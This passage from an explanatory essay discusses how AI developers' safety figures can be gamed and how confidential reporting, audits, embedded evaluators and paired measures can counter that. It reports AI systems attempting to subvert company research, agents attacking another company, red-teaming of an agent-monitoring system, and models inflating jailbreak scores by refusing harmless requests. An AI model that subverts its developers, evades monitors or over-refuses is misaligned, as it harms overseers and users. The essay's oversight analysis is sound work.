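Chan and colleagues advise governments to collect some of their 14 measures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. They suggest four candidates: how a company divides its compute, what share of its research spending goes to compute, how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the company's research. A record of a subversion attempt would include what the system tried to do and how the company noticed. Publishing it could worry customers and show attackers where the company is vulnerable.

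If only officials see A's safety share, A has no reason to relabel its testing to improve its place in a newspaper's table, but it may still have a reason to relabel it for the officials. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much of their research they have automated for fear of government intervention. A confidential figure is therefore still a target if the office that receives it can act on it. A government could send the figures to a statistics office that can't fine or license anybody. Companies would probably report more honestly, but the government would find it harder to respond to a bad figure.

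An industry total hides each company's contribution, which weakens the pressure further. This requires several companies of similar size, because if only A and B contribute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. A total can also mislead. Suppose A uses 6% of its 300 million chip-hours for safety and B uses 15% of its 200 million. The next year A uses 7% of 900 million and B uses 16% of 200 million. Both companies have raised the share of compute they use for safety, but the industry's share has fallen from 9.6% to 8.6%, because A uses a smaller share than B and its part of the industry's compute has grown from 60% to 82%. The government could avoid this by also publishing how many companies raised their share.

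This protection prevents the public from comparing developers, so customers and job applicants can't favor the companies that do more. If A halved its safety research and the officials did nothing, nobody outside would know there was anything to complain about. A government that collects confidential figures could at least publish which companies reported, which measures they left out and how often it intervened.

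Another option is to let a few outsiders see the details and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

### What auditors can confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It describes four assurance levels, so readers know how far to trust each audit.

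| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Compute records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
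| 3, high | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least level 1 for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As of January 2026, they did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible.

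The word "audited" next to A's 6.0% would tell readers little unless the level of the audit was also given. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. At level 2, auditors would see compute records and could check whether A had labelled its jobs correctly. They would be likely to notice a large training run that A had left out of the denominator only at level 3.

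Confirming that a number is correct doesn't establish that it matters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the item it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Auditors may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier one that only employees use. The company may change a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and the website may be well protected while the servers that store the model are not.

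Suppose an auditor confirms that developer A's public chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests. A also sells a version without the usual filters, which receives 5% of all harmful requests and refuses only 40% of them. Out of 1,000 harmful requests across both versions, the chatbot answers 19 and the other version answers 30. The 98% figure is correct, but most of the harmful answers come from a product the auditor did not examine.

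To judge whether a figure is relevant, an auditor has to ask what people will conclude from it and whether it supports that conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the audit when they find something unexpected. This makes audits harder to compare, since auditors of different developers may measure different things. Brundage and colleagues suggest testing how often auditors who receive the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

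They also expect Goodhart's law to affect audits. If a company can pass by meeting a fixed list of requirements, it will optimise for the list, and a list that takes years to revise will soon be out of date. They propose keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. Auditors would keep their test questions secret and could plant recognisable data among them, so they could later tell whether the company had trained a model on the questions. A separate body would audit the auditors, for example by having a second firm repeat an audit. But a pass at level 2 can also become a target if customers start to demand it, and companies would then look for the auditor who grants it most easily.

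The timing of an audit has to suit the figure. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028, which would suit A's share of compute because that figure covers a whole year. Results from a test of how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards can go out of date much sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the company makes an important change. A registry of AI auditors, which California's AB 1405 deals with, can help readers find out who checked a figure, but A could still pick the most lenient auditor on the list.

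### When an audit makes cheating unprofitable

An audit reduces the pressure to cheat only if getting caught costs enough. Let $R$ be the reward for a better figure, $c$ the cost of faking it, $q$ the chance that the auditor notices and $L$ the loss if that happens. If A also loses the reward when the auditor catches it, its expected gain from faking is

$$(1-q)R - c - qL$$

In the earlier example, A could raise its safety share from 12% to 16% by moving $20 million of compute to safety, or by paying its accountants $50,000 to reclassify some testing. Suppose the auditor has a 30% chance of noticing the reclassification. If first place in the newspaper's table is worth $5 million to A, faking the increase is profitable unless the penalty for getting caught is more than about $11.5 million. A larger penalty would stop A from faking, but A still wouldn't spend $20 million to win $5 million,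 so the audit would make the figure accurate without increasing safety research.

If first place is worth $30 million, the honest improvement earns A $10 million. Faking earns more than that unless getting caught costs over $36.5 million. Anyone who attaches a bigger reward to a figure therefore needs a more thorough audit or a heavier penalty.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can call the reclassification false. If the definition of safety research leaves unclear whether pre-release testing counts, A can defend either answer, and the audit won't deter A from reclassifying.

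### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the word "or" means a company can follow it by working only with an evaluator, who can test a model without checking any figure the company has published.

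Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Outsiders had already done some checking by then. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways the review anticipated. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

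Anthropic acted on its pledge in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them, but Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Evaluators in the lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over what reviewers could publish.

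OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

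Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the assessors' published terms. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of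 assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but not the pledge.

The early results are useful. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October and November. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A count of OpenAI's monitoring staff could not have revealed them. But none of the assignments ITPro describes includes checking how much OpenAI spends on safety or how many people work on it, so embedded evaluators may improve public knowledge of the models' risks while leaving the figures for safety effort unchecked.

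It also matters who pays the evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor on a fixed fee hopes for the next contract or for continued access. Under rules in other industries, getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client is a warning sign, but so few companies build the most capable models that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that. Charities or an industry-wide levy could fund the evaluators instead, though the money would have to come from people with less to gain from a favourable report.

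### The case for reputational pressure

The Future of Life Institute wants the AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that comparing companies publicly can counteract this. Such pressure doesn't require a new law and can reach practices that no law covers. A figure may also change nothing if it has no consequences. Hospital waits in England fell under strict targets relative to those in Scotland, where the government did little to enforce its targets.

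Some changes since the Index began are consistent with this argument. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, and Meta started answering the survey. Nobody knows whether the companies would have done so without the Index, because there is no comparable group of companies that the institute didn't grade. Over the same period, the four highest-ranked companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, which the Index's reviewers called "moving goalposts".

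Cost may explain the difference. Publishing a policy takes some lawyers a few weeks, while pausing a major model could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. If a better grade is worth only a few million in publicity and hiring, the company will probably make the cheap improvements and ignore the expensive ones. Reputational pressure would then work best for modest, specific steps that a company has merely neglected.

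### Several measures that constrain each other

Gasser and colleagues object to holding developers to a single score, because it can rise while one of its parts gets worse. They propose using several measures that constrain one another. For example, software that selects job applicants needs separate measures of whether it picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works on new kinds of applicant. Improving one of these often makes another worse, so a developer can't easily look good by focusing on only one.

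Developer A could report its jailbreak score (the share of attempts to get around its safeguards that its model resists) alongside the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Suppose the jailbreak score rises from 90% to 99%, while refusals of harmless medical questions rise from 5% to 30%. Together, these figures suggest that A mostly made the model refuse more of everything, but someone who saw only the jailbreak score would think A had greatly improved its safeguards.

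Pairing doesn't help if A trains its model on both sets of questions. It also takes more work, since every extra measure needs its own definition and check. Readers who want a ranking will be tempted to average the measures again.

### Watching for decay

Gasser and colleagues expect every measure to become less reliable over time, so they want regulators or auditors to check regularly whether each one still tracks what it should. They list four warning signs: scores suddenly reach the maximum, the best systems become hard to tell apart, gains on the test don't appear in real outcomes, or test questions turn up in training data. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

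An invented series of jailbreak scores shows the other three signs:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 62% | 84% | 97% |
| Developer B | 71% | 88% | 98% |
| Developer C | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Developer D | 87% | 93% | 99% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 25 points | 9 points | 2 points |
| Serious misuse per million conversations | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The average failure rate on the test fell from 25% to 2%, a drop of over 90%, but serious misuse fell by only 11%. The developers may have trained their models on the test. They may also have made real progress while attackers became more persistent or investigators got better at finding misuse. Outside testers could distinguish between these explanations by trying new, secret attacks of similar difficulty. A's progress is mostly real if its model resists 95% of them, but if the model resists only 65%, the public test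 no longer reliably measures resistance to attacks.

A shrinking gap between developers can also be a sign of progress. If all four publish a whistleblowing policy, that indicator no longer distinguishes between them, because they have all done what it was meant to encourage. Gasser and colleagues base their claim that decay is inevitable largely on public benchmarks, which developers can train on. The claim is less convincing for simple facts that anyone can check.

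Gasser and colleagues also propose expiry dates, after which a measure becomes invalid unless somebody shows that it still works. An expiry date is stricter than a review date because the measure lapses if nobody acts. However, a company that scores badly on a measure could exploit this by delaying the review until the measure expires.

It would be safer to let only the consequences expire, so that developers keep reporting the figure but rankings, licences and bonuses no longer depend on it. This would preserve the series and could reveal past distortion. Suppose newspapers stopped ranking safety shares, and the next year A's reported share fell from 19% to 12% while its safety staff and experiments stayed the same. Readers would have good reason to think that the missing seven points had come from relabelling.

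### A rule for acceptable targets

Many of these difficulties come from measures that a company can easily improve without doing any safety work. This suggests that an indicator may be used as a target when the easiest way to improve it is to do the safety work it is meant to measure. A better audit can make an indicator suitable as a target by making the figure harder to improve dishonestly.

The rule is sometimes too strict. It would have ruled out England's waiting-time targets, because hospitals could alter their records more easily than they could treat patients faster. Yet real waits fell. Following the rule therefore means giving up some real improvements to avoid reported improvements that didn't happen.

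The rule can also be too lenient. It allows the number of safety testers as a target, even if a company raises that number by moving people out of monitoring. The rule therefore needs a second condition, that improving the indicator doesn't take people or money from safety work that nobody measures. Neither condition stops people from reading too much into an acceptable target, as BP did with its refineries' injury rates.

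| Indicator | Cheapest way to improve it | Acceptable target? | Who should see and check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing access | Days: hand over an unfinished version early. Level of access: grant more access | Days, no. Level of access to the release version, yes | The public sees it, and the testers confirm it |
| Published whistleblowing policy | Publish one | Yes, for openness only | Anyone can see and check it |
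| Compute share | Relabel existing work | No | The public sees percentages, a regulator sees amounts, and an auditor checks the records |
| Jailbreak score | Train on published attacks, or refuse more of everything | Not on a public test. Possibly with secret attacks and a paired measure of harmless requests refused | The public sees the results, and outside testers keep the attacks |
| Incident count | Look for fewer incidents, or disclose fewer | No | A regulator sees the details, and the public sees counts by severity |

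External testing access is a suitable indicator only if it is carefully defined. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose a common classification of the kinds of access evaluators can have. With a classification like this, a company could reach a higher level only by letting testers see or do more. The levels need detail because OpenAI and Anthropic both have "embedded" assessors but give them different freedom to interview staff and publish.

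The whistleblowing policy passes easily, but it measures very little. OpenAI already had a public policy when it dismissed three employees in October 2026. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, a public policy doesn't show whether employees feel safe speaking to outsiders. A confidential staff survey would be better evidence, provided the company couldn't see individual answers.

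The incident count fails badly, but a related measure might pass. Developers would report their incidents to a regulator in confidence. Whenever a journalist or researcher revealed an incident, the regulator would check whether the company had already reported it. A company that had reported eight of ten such incidents would score 80%. Because a company can't know which incidents outsiders will discover, the easiest reliable way to score well is to look for incidents and report all of them. The measure would still miss incidents that only the company could notice, and with ten cases a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. But a regulator could publish the score and attach a penalty to it without giving companies a reason to stop looking for incidents.
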